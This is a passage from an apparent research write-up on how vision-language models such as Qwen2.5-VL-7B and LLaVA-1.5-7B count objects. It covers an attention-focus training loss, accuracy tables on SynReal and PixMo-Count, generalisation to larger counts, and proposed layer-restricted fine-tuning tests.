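A coarse total can't easily produce such gaps, because 11 objects should be about as hard to estimate as 12, so the gaps are some of the better evidence for a fault in reporting. However, 12 was the largest number in the set, and a model that answered "12" for many crowded images would be accurate on images of 12 without recognising 12 objects. Adding a constant to the model's score for the missing numeral would show whether it encodes a precise count. If it then answered 11 mainly for images of 11, a preference among numerals had hidden a usable count. It would have no precise count to recover if it answered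 11 equally often for images of 10, 11 and 12.

### Training on synthetic dots

Che and colleagues measured what each of the three parts of their training on dots and polygons contributed: fine-tuning added weights on the correct answers, penalising attention that strayed from the objects, and sharpening the heads that patching had picked out. The penalty was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focus}} = -\sum_j g(j)\,\log q(j),$$

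where $q(j)$ is the share of image attention that goes to token $j$, and $g(j)$ is a target share that is highest at the objects' centres. The table shows how accuracy changed for Qwen2.5-VL-7B as they added each part.

| Training | Generated photographs (SynReal) | Real photographs (PixMo-Count) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 79.8% | 61.7% |
| With attention penalty | 82.3% | 63.3% |
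| With sharpened heads | 84.8% | 64.2% |

More than half of the gain on both sets came from ordinary fine-tuning. The attention penalty added 2.6 and 1.7 points, which modestly supports the idea that models attend to the wrong places. Transfer varied between models. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on new dot images rose from 24% to 75%, but its accuracy on PixMo-Count rose by less than one point. Some of its improvement on dots may have come from learning to reply with a usable number.

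The training also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on three general visual reasoning benchmarks by 1.5 points, while training on the names of colours and shapes lowered it by 0.3. Che and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that counting uses some of the same mechanisms as other visual reasoning. However, the colour-and-shape training also used fewer images and changed a different set of weights.

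The most informative gains were on counts outside the training range. Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on images with at most ten objects, but it improved on 11 to 20 dots and on 21 to 30, where its accuracy rose from 10% to 18%. These gains can't come from learning to match larger totals to their numerals, but a more precise encoded total would explain them.

However, the improvement was smaller than a uniform gain in precision would produce. After training, the model was right on 95.4% of images with one to ten dots, which corresponds to a Weber fraction of about 0.037. With the same precision on 11 to 20 dots, it would have been right about 63% of the time instead of 48%. So some of what it learned was probably specific to the trained numbers. It could have learned to match those totals to numerals more accurately, to encode those totals better, or both.

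This result is still compatible with a weaker form of the reporting explanation, because the added weights span all the layers and could have improved the transfer of an existing total to the answer. To test this, researchers could train one model with added weights only before layer 15, where the image tokens still carry the count, and another with added weights only after layer 22, when the transfer is largely over. If the late weights alone produced most of the gain on 11 to 20 dots, the original model probably had a good total and reported it badly. If only the early weights helped, the total itself needed improvement.
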